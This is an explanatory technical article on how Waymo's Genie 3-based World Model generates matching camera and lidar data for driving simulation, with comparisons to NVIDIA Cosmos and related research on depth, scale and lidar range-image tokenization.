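# How the Waymo World Model turns Genie 3's video knowledge into camera and lidar output

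## What Waymo announced and how its cars see

The Waymo World Model is a driving simulator that generates artificial camera images and lidar data for the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis. Lidar measures distance with laser light. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced the simulator in a blog post on 6 February 2026.

Waymo started from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind introduced in August 2025. A world model predicts how a scene will evolve and how actions change it, and Genie 3 does this by generating video that a user can move through. Waymo then trained it further for driving, a step called post-training. Waymo says this step transfers what Genie 3 learned from flat video into "3D lidar outputs unique to Waymo's hardware suite". The announcement gives no more detail about how the model produces lidar data.

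The simulator is for testing and training the Waymo Driver, the company's name for the software and sensors that operate its cars. By February 2026 the Driver had covered nearly 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. Tornadoes are very rare even in that many road miles. The post shows simulated drives toward a tornado, through a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, behind a badly loaded vehicle and up to an elephant. Transport Topics' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) quotes a Waymo spokeswoman as saying that older simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect". She declined to say whether Waymo had simulated stopped school buses or a city-wide power cut, both of which had already caused its cars trouble.

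For a test to mean much, the simulated world has to respond to the car. In closed-loop simulation, the Driver receives sensor data and chooses how to steer and brake. The simulator then moves the car and produces sensor data for its new position, and the cycle repeats. *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, which presents NVIDIA's own driving simulator, defines the term the same way. Replaying a recording gives a weaker test. If the recorded car braked for a cyclist and the new software does not, the images still show the view from the braking car, and the traffic behind still slows down for it. Waymo likens this to "stepping into a video replay" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The February post opens with a clip of the Driver evading a vehicle travelling the wrong way. The clip follows a real event at first, then switches to camera and lidar images from the World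 Model.

Waymo had generated synthetic lidar before the February announcement. Its earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, shows a real street scene next to generated camera and lidar views of it. In that system, generative models produced the sensor data from a compact, structured description of the scene, and engineers could change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt. The system announced in February starts from Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on general video, instead of Waymo's own models. Genie 3 is no longer DeepMind's newest world model. Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026 and gave access to selected testers, as Gangwar reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (2026).

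### What a camera and a lidar record

A camera records a grid of pixels, each holding the colour and brightness of the light that arrived from one direction during a short exposure. This information lets a car read a sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one, but pixels don't record distance. A small car nearby and a large one farther away can fill the same part of the image. Software can estimate depth from perspective, movement or a second camera, but the estimate can be wrong.

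A lidar supplies its own light. It sends out a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. The pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance is half the path that the light covered:

distance = (speed of light × time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, which is a billionth of a second. If the echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the object is 30 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres, and an accuracy of one centimetre requires timing to about 67 trillionths of a second.

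Engineers call each detected echo a return. Each return has a distance and a strength, or intensity. The intensity depends on how far away the surface is, how well it reflects and the angle at which the pulse hits it. The reflective coating on a road sign sends back far more light than asphalt does. Some pulses produce no return because they go off into the sky or a smooth surface deflects them. A convincing imitation of lidar therefore has to reproduce these missing returns as well as the distances.

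Because the lidar fired the pulse in a known direction, each return also gives the position of a point in space. If the beam that produced the echo from 30 metres pointed two degrees below the horizontal, the point is about one metre lower than the sensor (30 × sin 2° ≈ 1.05) and almost 30 metres in front of it. One full scan of the surroundings, called a sweep, collects a great many such points, which together form a three-dimensional point cloud. Waymo's post includes interactive viewers for what it calls 4D point clouds, with time as the fourth dimension.

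The generated camera and lidar outputs have to agree, which makes the simulator's job harder than generating ordinary video, which only has to look right to a viewer. If the picture shows an elephant 12 metres ahead, the lidar must contain returns from the same animal, with the same outline, at a distance that corresponds to an echo after 80 nanoseconds. In the next sweep, the elephant must have moved by the same amount in both the picture and the lidar.

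### The sensors on a Waymo car

The current system is the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver. Waymo (2024) introduced it with 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones, giving overlapping views up to 500 metres from the car. The previous generation, on the Jaguar I-PACE, had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to the news site Electrek.

Waymo (2026) described the sensors in more detail in the same month as the World Model. The cameras use a 17-megapixel imager, and its higher resolution is one reason the car needs fewer cameras. Some of the lidars are short-range units, which Waymo placed to add accurate distances to the camera images close to the car. A few centimetres matter there, for example next to a pedestrian or an opening car door. Radar uses radio waves to track the distance, speed and size of objects, and it keeps working in rain, fog and darkness.

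Waymo fits this system to more than one vehicle, including the Hyundai IONIQ 5 and the Ojai, a van-like robotaxi. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced the Ojai's first public rides in May. The company rearranges the sensors to suit each body, which matters for the simulator because a lidar on the roof and a lidar near the bumper receive different returns from the same parked car and have different blind spots. Output "unique to Waymo's hardware suite" presumably has to reproduce a particular arrangement of particular sensors, though the post does not name the generation or the vehicle.

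The post says the World Model's output includes camera and lidar data, but it does not mention radar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a component of the Driver that fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs over time. A full test of the Driver in a generated world would therefore need either radar data or a version of the software that can run without it. Waymo has not explained which it uses.

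### What Waymo has and has not disclosed

The announcement is a showcase with captions, and it describes what the simulator can do far more fully than how it works.

| Subject | What Waymo disclosed | What Waymo did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Genie 3, with post-training for driving | The architecture (how the network's parts fit together) and the model's size |
| Output | Camera images and lidar data | The lidar format, the image resolution and the vehicle whose sensors the output imitates |
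| Control | Driving actions, scene layout and language | How each kind of input enters the model |
| Video conversion | The model turns dashcam or phone video into a camera and lidar simulation | How it fills in the views and distances that the video lacks |
| Long scenes | A more efficient variant runs them with much less computing | How Waymo made the variant, and on what hardware it runs |
| Training data | Google DeepMind pre-trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied set of videos | Which recordings Waymo used for post-training, and how many |
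| Accuracy | General descriptions such as "high-fidelity" | Any measured comparison with real sensor data |

Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. Driving actions set the simulated car's path, so engineers can test what would have happened if it had kept going instead of yielding. Scene layout controls the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. Language prompts change the weather or time of day, or generate an entire scene from a description.

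Waymo's later publications have done little to fill the right-hand column. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, argues for closed-loop simulation and for combining several kinds of sensor, but adds no technical detail about the World Model. The posts on the front page of Waymo's blog in late October 2026 covered new cities, airport pickups, a new version of the Ojai and crash statistics. On accuracy, Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reported that Waymo cites internal benchmarks of realism, without figures.

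### A comparable system with a published method

The chipmaker NVIDIA has built a similar simulator. Its technical report, *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), describes at length a pair of models that generate matching camera and lidar data for driving. NVIDIA also published code and trained models, which Joshi presented on 5 November in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026).

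The first of these Cosmos driving models, Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto, generates a whole clip at once. Each moment of a camera's video can depend on later moments as well as earlier ones, which helps consistency but rules out live interaction, because the end of the clip is generated together with its beginning. Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto is the faster, streaming version. It generates the scene in 0.4-second pieces, each of which depends only on what came before, so new instructions can arrive between pieces. NVIDIA trained both models on recordings from up to 11 cameras at 30 frames per second and a lidar that sweeps the full circle ten times per second.

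NVIDIA's project closely resembles Waymo's. NVIDIA also began with a general model, from the family it introduced in June in *Cosmos 3* (2026). That model could already generate driving video for a single camera, and NVIDIA extended it to many cameras and to lidar. Engineers steer the output with text and a moving map of the road and its users. Like Waymo, NVIDIA has both a fuller model and a faster one.

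There are also differences, some of them large. Cosmos 3 and Genie 3 are different models, and NVIDIA's models produce one lidar stream, while a Waymo car carries four lidars. NVIDIA also scaled its camera recordings down to 720 lines or fewer for training. A standard 720-line frame has about 0.9 million pixels, roughly one eighteenth of what Waymo's 17-megapixel imager records. It is unknown whether Waymo generates images at close to full resolution.

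The Cosmos driving models therefore show one way to do the job, in enough detail to follow each step, but they are not evidence of how Waymo did it. NVIDIA's report also leaves open whether the simulators are useful for evaluating a driving system, which separate closed-loop tests would have to establish.

### How such a model generates sensor data

The most basic machine-learning idea in systems of this kind is the world model. Given the last few moments of a street scene and an instruction to steer left, it produces the images that should come next, with the parked cars ahead sliding to the right of the frame. The network learns this movement from many recordings rather than from a rule written by a programmer. Training adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions resemble what happened next in the recordings.

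Generating raw video pixel by pixel takes too much computation, so most such systems work on a compressed version. A separate network, the tokenizer, turns images into latents, which are much shorter lists of numbers, and later turns latents back into images. In NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, the tokenizer turns a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames into a single latent position with 48 numbers. The patch has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so the compression is 64 to one. The generating network works only with latents, so any detail the tokenizer loses, such as the exact edge of a distant kerb, is gone before generation starts.

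The latents themselves come out of noise. In denoising, the model begins with random numbers and changes them in steps until they form the latents of a plausible scene. It acquires the skill from damaged examples. During training, software takes a clean latent *x*, draws a random value *n*, and mixes the two:

*z* = (1 − *s*) *x* + *s* *n*

Here *s* runs from 0, which leaves the latent clean, to 1, which leaves only noise. The network receives *z* and *s* and must predict *n* − *x*, the direction from the clean latent to the noise. Suppose that one number in the latent is 0.8 and the random value is −0.4. At *s* = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2 recovers the original 0.8.

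With a real scene, the network does not have the clean answer, and at high noise many different streets would fit the same random numbers. Its first prediction is a blurred mix of these streets, so it moves only part of the way toward that prediction, makes a new one from the slightly cleaner result, and continues. Text, maps and earlier frames narrow the possibilities at every step. Using inputs that the output must follow is called conditioning. NVIDIA uses this form of denoising for both camera and lidar. Waymo does not mention latents or denoising in its post.

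During pre-training, a network learns how things generally look and move from a very large and varied collection of data. Post-training then continues from the resulting weights, using narrower data to prepare the network for a particular job. A network with good general weights can already generate a wet road at dusk or an animal walking before post-training begins. The driving recordings have to teach it what general video lacks, which for Waymo includes lidar data.

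## Why start from a general video model

Waymo built its simulator by adapting Genie 3, a model that had already learned from general video. It could instead have reconstructed recorded drives in 3D or trained a generative model from scratch on its own driving logs. Starting from a general video model lets Waymo simulate scenes its cars have never encountered, but the simulator lacks a 3D model of the street built from real measurements.

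### Reconstructing a recorded drive

Reconstruction starts from the camera images of one real drive, often with the lidar data. The most common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a very large number of soft-edged ellipsoids called Gaussians, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. Software draws the ellipsoids from the recorded camera position, compares the drawing with the photograph and adjusts the ellipsoids to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the drawings closely match the photographs, and the software can draw the scene from positions near the recorded ones.

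The results are faithful close to the original route, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes such methods as well suited to what-if tests inside recorded scenes. These methods can also imitate lidar. NeuRAD, for example, reproduces how the laser beam widens and which pulses produce no return.

When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, its cameras can expose surfaces that were never in view during the drive. If a parked van hid part of the pavement throughout, no photograph constrains the ellipsoids behind it, so when the camera moves sideways, the rendered image shows a hole or a smear there.

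Surfaces that the cameras did record can also look wrong from a new position, because the fitting only tests how they look from the recorded positions. Suppose a patch of wall is 20 metres ahead, but the fitting places it at 25 metres and makes it a quarter larger. It looks the same from the recorded position. If the camera then moves three metres to the left, and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels (a measure of how strongly it magnifies), the real patch would shift by 1,000 × 3 ÷ 20 = 150 pixels. The misplaced patch shifts by only 120, which leaves it 30 pixels out of line with its surroundings. A recording made from several well-separated positions would expose the error, but a car driving straight ahead gets little sideways movement relative to the things in front of it.

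Waymo says splatting suffers "visual breakdowns" on routes far from the original because observations are missing. The severity depends on the distance and the method. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi's account of its own simulator, reports that one recent method, ExtraGS, produces much better images after lane changes by adding artificial views from new positions to the training images.

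Fitting a scene also takes tens of minutes to hours per recorded sequence, according to the same report. Xiaomi trained a network that predicts the ellipsoids in about 10 seconds per clip, which removes most of that time, but a faster method still has no record of the pavement behind the van. A reconstruction also does not contain an elephant that was absent from the original scene, and like a replay it contains only the recorded behaviour of other road users.

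### Training from scratch on driving logs

A generator can produce things that no camera recorded if it has learned what they look like. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns everything from the company's driving logs. This requires a very large collection of recordings, but each one comes from the right sensors in the right places on the car. The logs also contain the car's steering and speed, which the network needs to learn how actions change the view.

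Waymo says that most simulation models in the industry work this way and therefore learn "only from limited experience". The concern is variety more than volume, because another million miles of commuting adds many more examples of traffic lights but very few of floods. The argument is plausible, but Waymo has not published a comparison of a model trained from scratch and an adapted model that both use the same driving data.

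*Xiaomi Auto World Model* offers some indirect support. It reports that generators trained from scratch to predict each frame only from earlier ones lack the general knowledge of scenes needed for good images. Xiaomi addressed this by first training the network with access to both earlier and later frames, then restricting it to earlier ones. This fix changed the order of training, so it does not show that general video would have helped.

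Waymo's own earlier generators are hard to classify. Its synthetic camera and lidar views of December 2025 were based on a compact scene description that listed objects, their attributes and the road layout. This description came from what Waymo calls its Foundation Model, a large network that also underlies the Driver and the Critic, which grades the Driver's driving. Structured inputs specified the other road users and the traffic lights.

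A compact scene description is easy to edit and takes little compute to simulate, but the sensor generators have to fill in a lot of detail. An entry can give the position and size of a floating sofa, but the generator must have learned how a half-submerged sofa appears in camera and lidar data. Waymo did not disclose what data it trained those generators on, or whether it trained them from scratch. In February it presented the World Model as the part of its simulator that generates realistic environments, but did not explain what happened to the earlier generators.

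### Adapting a general video model

General video shows a far greater variety of floods, animals, fires and furniture than driving logs do, so post-training can focus on what is specific to the car. The developer needs access to a general video model, which Waymo has through its sister company, and enough driving data to adapt it.

Adapting a general video model for driving simulation involves more than improving its images. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a driving simulator made from a general video model with two billion weights. According to the paper, a video model lacks broad coverage of driving situations, ways for engineers to alter the simulated world, and the ability to generate repeatedly using only the information available at that moment of the simulation. The *HelloWorld* system generates seven matching camera views and has an additional branch for lidar.

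The weakness of this approach is geometry. A splatted scene has one set of ellipsoids, so a lamp post stays in the same place each time the car passes. A video model has to generate the lamp post again in every frame, and small mistakes can move it. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* compares the two approaches and rates reconstruction as strong on geometric consistency and pure generation as weak, with drift over long periods.

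Some developers therefore combine reconstruction and generation. Xiaomi draws a rough view from its reconstruction and gives it to the video generator as a guide, so the generator follows measured shapes where they exist and fills in the rest. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) does something similar for lidar, with a generator that can take a stored 3D record of the scene as an input. Waymo calls its World Model "fully learned" and contrasts it with purely reconstructive methods. Waymo has not described any stored 3D scene inside the model.

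### What Genie 3 does

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. A user describes a world in text and can move through it immediately. The video runs at 720p and 24 frames per second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame.

Genie 3 generates this video frame by frame, basing each new frame on the description, the frames so far and the user's latest action. If the user turns left, the next frames show what lies to the left, including things not yet shown. This frame-by-frame method, called autoregressive generation, is harder than generating a whole clip at once because errors in earlier frames carry over into later ones.

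The model must also keep track of what it has already shown. If the user walks away from a building and comes back a minute later, the building should look the same, so Genie 3 has to use what it generated about 1,440 frames earlier and still generate the next frame on time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say its visual memory extends back up to one minute. In one of their examples, the trees beside a building leave the view and return unchanged. They say the worlds as a whole remain largely consistent for several minutes.

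Genie 3's consistency emerged from training, without an explicit 3D model. Gaussian splatting gets its consistency from a stored scene, as do neural radiance fields (NeRFs), an older technique in which a network stores the colour and density of each point in space. The advantage of Genie 3's approach is that anything in the world can change. While the simulation runs, the user can type an instruction to change the weather or add an object or a character, which Google DeepMind calls a promptable world event. With a stored scene, somebody would have to model the new object and light it correctly.

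Google DeepMind also tested Genie 3 with SIMA, a software agent that pursues goals in virtual worlds. SIMA sent movement commands, and Genie 3 generated the results without being given the goal. A closed-loop driving test has the same structure, and the simulator should not need the car's destination.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter list several limits, and they matter to different degrees for driving:

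- **Several interacting agents.** Modelling independent agents in a shared world accurately remains an open research problem. This is probably the most serious limit for driving, because much of the difficulty of a junction or a merge comes from people reacting to each other. Waymo's scene layout control lets engineers specify what other road users do, which would take some of that burden off the video model.
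- **Geographic accuracy.** Genie 3 cannot reproduce real places exactly. A test of how the Driver handles a tornado can take place on an invented road, but a test of one particular junction in San Francisco needs the right lanes and sightlines. Waymo can start such a simulation from a recording.
- **Duration.** A few minutes of interaction is enough for most near-collisions, which are over in seconds. It is too short for a whole ride, and Waymo singles out slow negotiations in narrow lanes as scenes that need longer runs.
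- **Text.** Readable writing often appears only if the user's description includes it. That would be a minor flaw in a fantasy world, but a driver has to read speed limits and temporary signs.
- **Range of actions.** The actions that an agent can perform directly are limited. A car needs few kinds of action, but the view has to respond to them precisely.

Genie 3, as announced, also produces only one video at a time and doesn't output distances. A sixth-generation Waymo car needs lidar data and 13 camera views that agree with each other, so post-training had to add much more than knowledge of roads.

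### What Genie 4 changed

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of the model on 27 October 2026. The new version adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. The more natural movement could be useful for driving, since a simulated pedestrian who moves strangely is a poor test of whether the Driver can predict what a real one will do.

Genie 4 also works with other Google models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* that Gemini Omni, a video generator, helps make the images realistic. A Gemini reasoning model breaks a requested event into steps, checks the incoming frames to see whether each step has happened, and changes the plan if the user intervenes.

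The published figures do not clearly show that Genie 4 runs longer than Genie 3. Gangwar reported that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of around one minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes in the Genie 3 announcement. The page also repeats the older warnings about interacting agents, real locations and text.

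There is no public evidence that Waymo has adopted Genie 4. The early application Google DeepMind describes is in robotics, and neither Deutscher nor Gangwar mentions Waymo. Waymo names only Genie 3 in its description of its World Model.

### How much 3D structure a video model learns

Waymo's plan depends on a video model containing information that helps generate lidar output. There is reason to expect this because when a camera moves past a row of trees, the near ones cross the frame faster than the far ones, and a network that predicts the next frames well has to reproduce the difference. But the network might do so by learning many visual patterns without learning a usable layout of the scene.

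In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They passed real videos through existing video models without changing the models' weights. For the generators, they added some noise to the video, ran a single denoising step and recorded the activity inside one layer of the network. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to take the activity for four frames of a video and predict the depth at each pixel, the position of each visible point in a shared coordinate system and the camera's movement. They used the same kind of probe for every model, so a better result indicates that that model's internal activity contained more accessible 3D information.

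The researchers used two collections of videos, CO3Dv2, which shows single objects from all sides, and DL3DV, which shows large, cluttered scenes. The errors are in relative units because the researchers normalised the size of every scene.

| Model under test | What it is | Objects: point error | Objects: depth error | Scenes: point error | Scenes: depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Image model, sees each frame alone | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 |
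| V-JEPA | Video model that does not generate video | 0.439 | 0.214 | 1.576 | 0.613 |
| CogVideoX | Older video generator | 0.485 | 0.231 | 1.748 | 0.608 |
| Aether | CogVideoX with further 3D training | 0.501 | 0.249 | 1.566 | 0.574 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video generator | 0.391 | 0.196 | 1.306 | 0.445 |
| WAN2.1-14B | Video generator | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R | Specialist trained on 3D data | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 |

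The best generator, WAN2.1-14B, came close to the 3D specialist, Fast3R, on objects and beat it on scenes, with 24% lower point error. The scenes are the fairer comparison because Fast3R was trained on the object videos but not the scene videos. DINOv2 did reasonably well at depth but badly at placing points from different frames in one shared space, which suggests that connecting frames over time matters a lot.

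Larger models did not always do better. The point error was 23% lower in the large version of WAN than in the small one, but 2% higher in the large version of CogVideoX. The larger WAN had also trained on additional high-quality video, which Huang and colleagues suspect explains its improvement. Aether's extra 3D training used mostly large synthetic scenes, and it improved results on scenes but slightly worsened them on objects. Post-training on narrow data can evidently make a model less general, which is a risk for anyone who wants to teach a model about roads without losing its ability to generate elephants.

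These results have limits. The reference answers came from another neural network, VGGT, which had access to all the frames, rather than from physical measurements. Neither collection consists of driving videos. Huang and colleagues could test only models with public weights, which excludes Genie 3. Information inside a network also does not guarantee consistent output. Huang and colleagues note that video generators with small amounts of 3D training still produce major geometric errors.

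Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, retrained the small version of the video generator WAN to output depth. They used 367,000 synthetic frames, for which rendering software supplies the exact depth of every pixel, and the work took less than 36 hours on eight H100 chips. On KITTI, a collection of real driving videos that the model had not trained on, its average error was 6.7% of the true distance, compared with 7.2% for Video Depth Anything, a conventional depth network trained on 60 million frames. On Sintel, an animated film, it did worse than the conventional network, with an average error of 44.5% against 39.7%.

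The comparison with 60 million frames counts only the depth data, not the enormous amount of video that WAN had already been trained on. Counting only the depth data makes sense for Waymo, because Google DeepMind had already trained Genie 3 on video. But the resulting depth estimates are far less accurate than lidar. A 6.7% error at 30 metres is about two metres, while lidar measures to within centimetres.

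Zhang and colleagues also found that depth predictions get worse when the model generates them the usual way, by removing random noise over several steps. Their model predicts depth in a single pass without random noise. When they used ten denoising steps instead, the error on a set of indoor videos rose from 7.3% to 9.7%. Starting from random noise produces a plausible answer, which may differ from the correct one. This matters when a simulator converts a real dashcam video, because the output has to match true distances, which a fully invented scene doesn't have.

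In *Video Generative Models as Geometry Learner*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) needed even less depth data. They used about 59,000 synthetic images to adapt Stable Video Diffusion, which normally turns a still picture into a short video. They trained it to treat the depth map as the next frame after the picture. It regenerates the picture in the same denoising process as the depth map, so that appearance and shape agree more closely. They report that the model rivals conventional networks trained on over 100 times as much data.

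In all this work, the network estimates depth from a picture it is given, whereas a simulator has to generate the picture and its distances together. *Iris-Z* (2026) comes closer, with one model that estimates depth and can still generate images from text. The paper also cites an earlier model, LDM3D, that produces an image and its depth map from a single prompt. Taken together, the evidence makes Waymo's approach credible, because it shows that large generators contain a lot of information about shape and that a modest amount of further training can bring it out.

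### Why video leaves the scale open

Most of these results concern relative depth, meaning which things are farther away and by what proportion. A lidar reports metres, and video alone does not determine them. The height of an object in an image follows from a simple formula:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away appears 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 30 = 50 pixels tall. An object 3 metres tall and 60 metres away also appears 50 pixels tall.

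Video from a moving camera does not show how far away an object is if the camera's speed is unknown. An object 30 metres away shifts by about 33 pixels when the camera moves one metre sideways, and an object 60 metres away shifts by the same amount when the camera moves two metres. If every length in the world doubled, including the camera's movement, the video would be identical.

The focal length matters too, and a random video from the internet usually comes without it. Yang and colleagues say their model, like most others, predicts depth without an absolute scale because of this dependence on the camera. *DepthSync* (2025) describes the same practice in video models, where developers rescale the depths of each sequence before training and so remove the absolute scale from the data. Huang and colleagues also removed the scale of their scenes, so their probe results don't show whether a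 video model contains that information.

The apparent size of a familiar object is a clue to its distance. Most cars are about 1.5 metres tall, so a car that fills 50 pixels is probably 30 metres away and not 60. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) trained Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro on its original data mixed with a small amount of data for other visual tasks, including synthetic scenes with known depths. The resulting model produces depth maps whose colours software can convert to metres. Averaged over four test collections, 92.9% of its depth values were close to the truth, against 91.8% for the specialist model Depth Anything 3. It still generated images about as well as before.

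The standard version of this score counts an estimate as close if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, which is generous. For an object at 30 metres, any estimate from 24 to 37.5 metres passes. Gabeur and colleagues worked with an image generator, so their result does not show that video models have learned the same information about size.

A car's fixed cameras add another clue to distance. If a camera sits two metres above a flat road, the base of an object 30 metres away appears 1,000 × 2 ÷ 30 ≈ 67 pixels below the horizon, and the base of one 60 metres away appears only 33 pixels below it. This distinguishes the two objects that were equally tall in the image. Recordings from a single type of car provide this clue, but general video doesn't, because it mixes phones, drones and film cameras at unknown heights.

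Lidar settles the scale by measurement. Suppose that a model assigns relative depths of 0.2 and 0.5 to two surfaces, and the lidar measures them at 15 and 30 metres. If the model's depths are correct apart from a scale and an offset, then

distance in metres = 50 × relative depth + 5

and a third surface with a relative depth of 0.7 is 40 metres away. Driving logs contain a great many such measurements for each moment of video, so post-training can teach a network to produce metres directly. An invented scene has no measurements to correct it, and few driving logs contain an elephant. The model would have to place the animal using the lanes and cars around it, whose distances the logs do cover, and the point where its feet meet the road.

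## How lidar is put into a form a video model can generate

Waymo has not said which format its World Model uses for lidar data. Waymo displays the results as 4D point clouds, but it could have converted these from any of the usual formats. Published lidar generators typically use the range image, which stores one sweep as a picture with distances in place of colours.

Video networks work on grids, so they need lidar data in a picture-like form. A point cloud is an unordered list of positions, and neighbouring entries may lie at opposite ends of a street. A network that takes in raw points has to keep working out which of them are close together. *GEM* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some networks of this kind spend about 90% of their running time organising the data.

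### The range image

Each row of a range image corresponds to one vertical beam angle, and each column to one horizontal direction. Each cell holds the distance the lidar measured at that angle and direction. *LiFi* (2026), which describes a system that generates lidar data from camera images, gives two advantages of this format. The grid preserves the target sensor's beam pattern, and software can convert it back into 3D points by a fixed rule.

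If *r* is the distance in a cell, *θ* the horizontal angle and *φ* the vertical angle, the position of the point is

*x* = *r* cos *φ* cos *θ*

*y* = *r* cos *φ* sin *θ*

*z* = *r* sin *φ*

with *x* pointing forward from the sensor, *y* to the left and *z* up. Take a cell with a distance of 20 metres, 30 degrees to the left and 5 degrees below the horizontal. The formula gives about (17.3, 10.0, −1.7), so the point is 17.3 metres ahead, 10 metres to the left and 1.7 metres below the sensor. If the sensor sits two metres above a flat road, the point is about 25 centimetres off the ground, where a car's wheel might be.

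To turn recorded points into a range image for training, software runs the calculation backwards:

*r* = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

*θ* = atan2(*y*, *x*)

*φ* = arcsin(*z* ÷ *r*)

Here atan2 gives a point's direction as seen from above. The software then assigns each point to the nearest beam direction. When two points fall into the same cell, the method in *Into the LidarVerse* keeps the nearer one. Converting points to a grid can therefore lose some of them, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *L3DR*. In practice, it loses none if the grid keeps the scanning pattern and is at least as fine as the spacing of the laser's measurements.

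The formula assumes that all the beams start from one point. The lasers in a spinning lidar sit at slightly different heights, so *LaGen* (2025) replaces *z* with *z* − *h* in the distance calculation, where *h* is the laser's height. The correction matters most at close range. At five metres, an offset of five centimetres changes the apparent angle by about 0.6 degrees, which can put a point in the wrong row.

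### How the Cosmos tokenizer compresses a sweep

Successive range images form a video, and a tokenizer can compress them much as it compresses camera frames. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, each sweep fills a grid of 128 rows and 1,800 columns. Each cell stores distance, intensity, and validity, which is one if there was a return and zero if there wasn't.

The tokenizer compresses each block of 16 by 16 cells into one latent position, or token, of 128 numbers. The 128 rows divide evenly into eight blocks, but the 1,800 columns would make 112.5, so NVIDIA pads the grid to 1,808 columns. The padding is circular, so columns from one edge continue the image at the other, which works because the left and right edges of a range image show neighbouring directions. Each sweep becomes 8 × 113 = 904 tokens.

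A block starts with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, so the compression is six to one, much less than the 64 to one NVIDIA uses for cameras. Part of the difference comes from how the two tokenizers handle time. The camera tokenizer merges four frames into one latent step, which works because frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. The lidar tokenizer keeps every sweep separate. Sweeps are a tenth of a second apart, so a car with a closing speed of 30 metres per second comes three metres nearer between sweeps.

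The grid also limits how much detail the output can have. With 1,800 columns around the full circle, neighbouring columns are 0.2 degrees apart, and the gap between them grows with distance:

gap = distance × angle in radians = 50 × 0.2 × π ÷ 180 ≈ 0.17 metres

At 50 metres, the measurements are about 17 centimetres apart, so a pedestrian half a metre wide covers three columns. At 100 metres, the same pedestrian covers one or two. Each token spans 16 columns, which is 2.8 metres at 50 metres. That is wider than a car, so the token's 128 numbers may have to encode both sides of the car and the background beside it.

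### LidarVerse and the choice of tokenizer

NVIDIA modelled this tokenizer on the one in LidarVerse, a lidar-only generator. Most video tokenizers use convolution, which combines each cell with its neighbours using the same fixed weights everywhere in the image. In a range image, a neighbouring cell may belong to a surface many metres farther away, and mixing the two blurs the edge between them. *Into the LidarVerse* replaces convolution with attention, which calculates from the data how much weight to give each neighbour. Each position draws on a window five rows high and 35 columns wide, and other layers connect it to earlier sweeps. At the same compression, attention cut the average distance error from 1.5% to 0.5% of the true distance.

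Other developers adapt an existing video tokenizer. *UniDriveDreamer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the tokenizer of the video generator Wan 2.1 and trains it further on range images of 32 rows and 1,024 columns. It repeats each row four times to make the sparse image denser, which produces 128 rows but adds no information. *HelloWorld* adapts the same tokenizer, putting distance in the first two colour channels and validity in the third. This approach reuses more of what the network has already learned, but the network learned it from photographs, where slightly soft edges do little harm.

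The LidarVerse generator also began as a video model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5, which has two billion weights. The developers changed its input and output layers to fit lidar latents and trained it on about 4.4 hours of lidar recordings. That is a small amount of data for a model of this size, which suggests that adapting a video model to lidar is practical. However, the paper doesn't show how much the video training helped, because its controlled comparisons vary the tokenizer, the memory and the mix of tasks but not the starting model.

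LidarVerse can take up to four kinds of input: earlier sweeps, a map with boxes for the other road users, a stored 3D record of the scene, and text. Training includes or drops these inputs at random, so one network learns to generate a street from a map, continue a recording, and show a recorded street from a new path. The map and boxes also enter as a range image, which stores the distance at which each beam would first meet a lane line or box.

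LidarVerse keeps the shape of the street stable over a long simulation by storing the surfaces it has already generated. It generates four sweeps at a time, converts them into points, and sorts the points into 15-centimetre cubes fixed in the simulated world. Once three sweeps have put a point in the same cube, the system treats the surface there as confirmed. Before generating the next four sweeps, it calculates a range image of all the confirmed surfaces from the car's new position and gives that image to the network.

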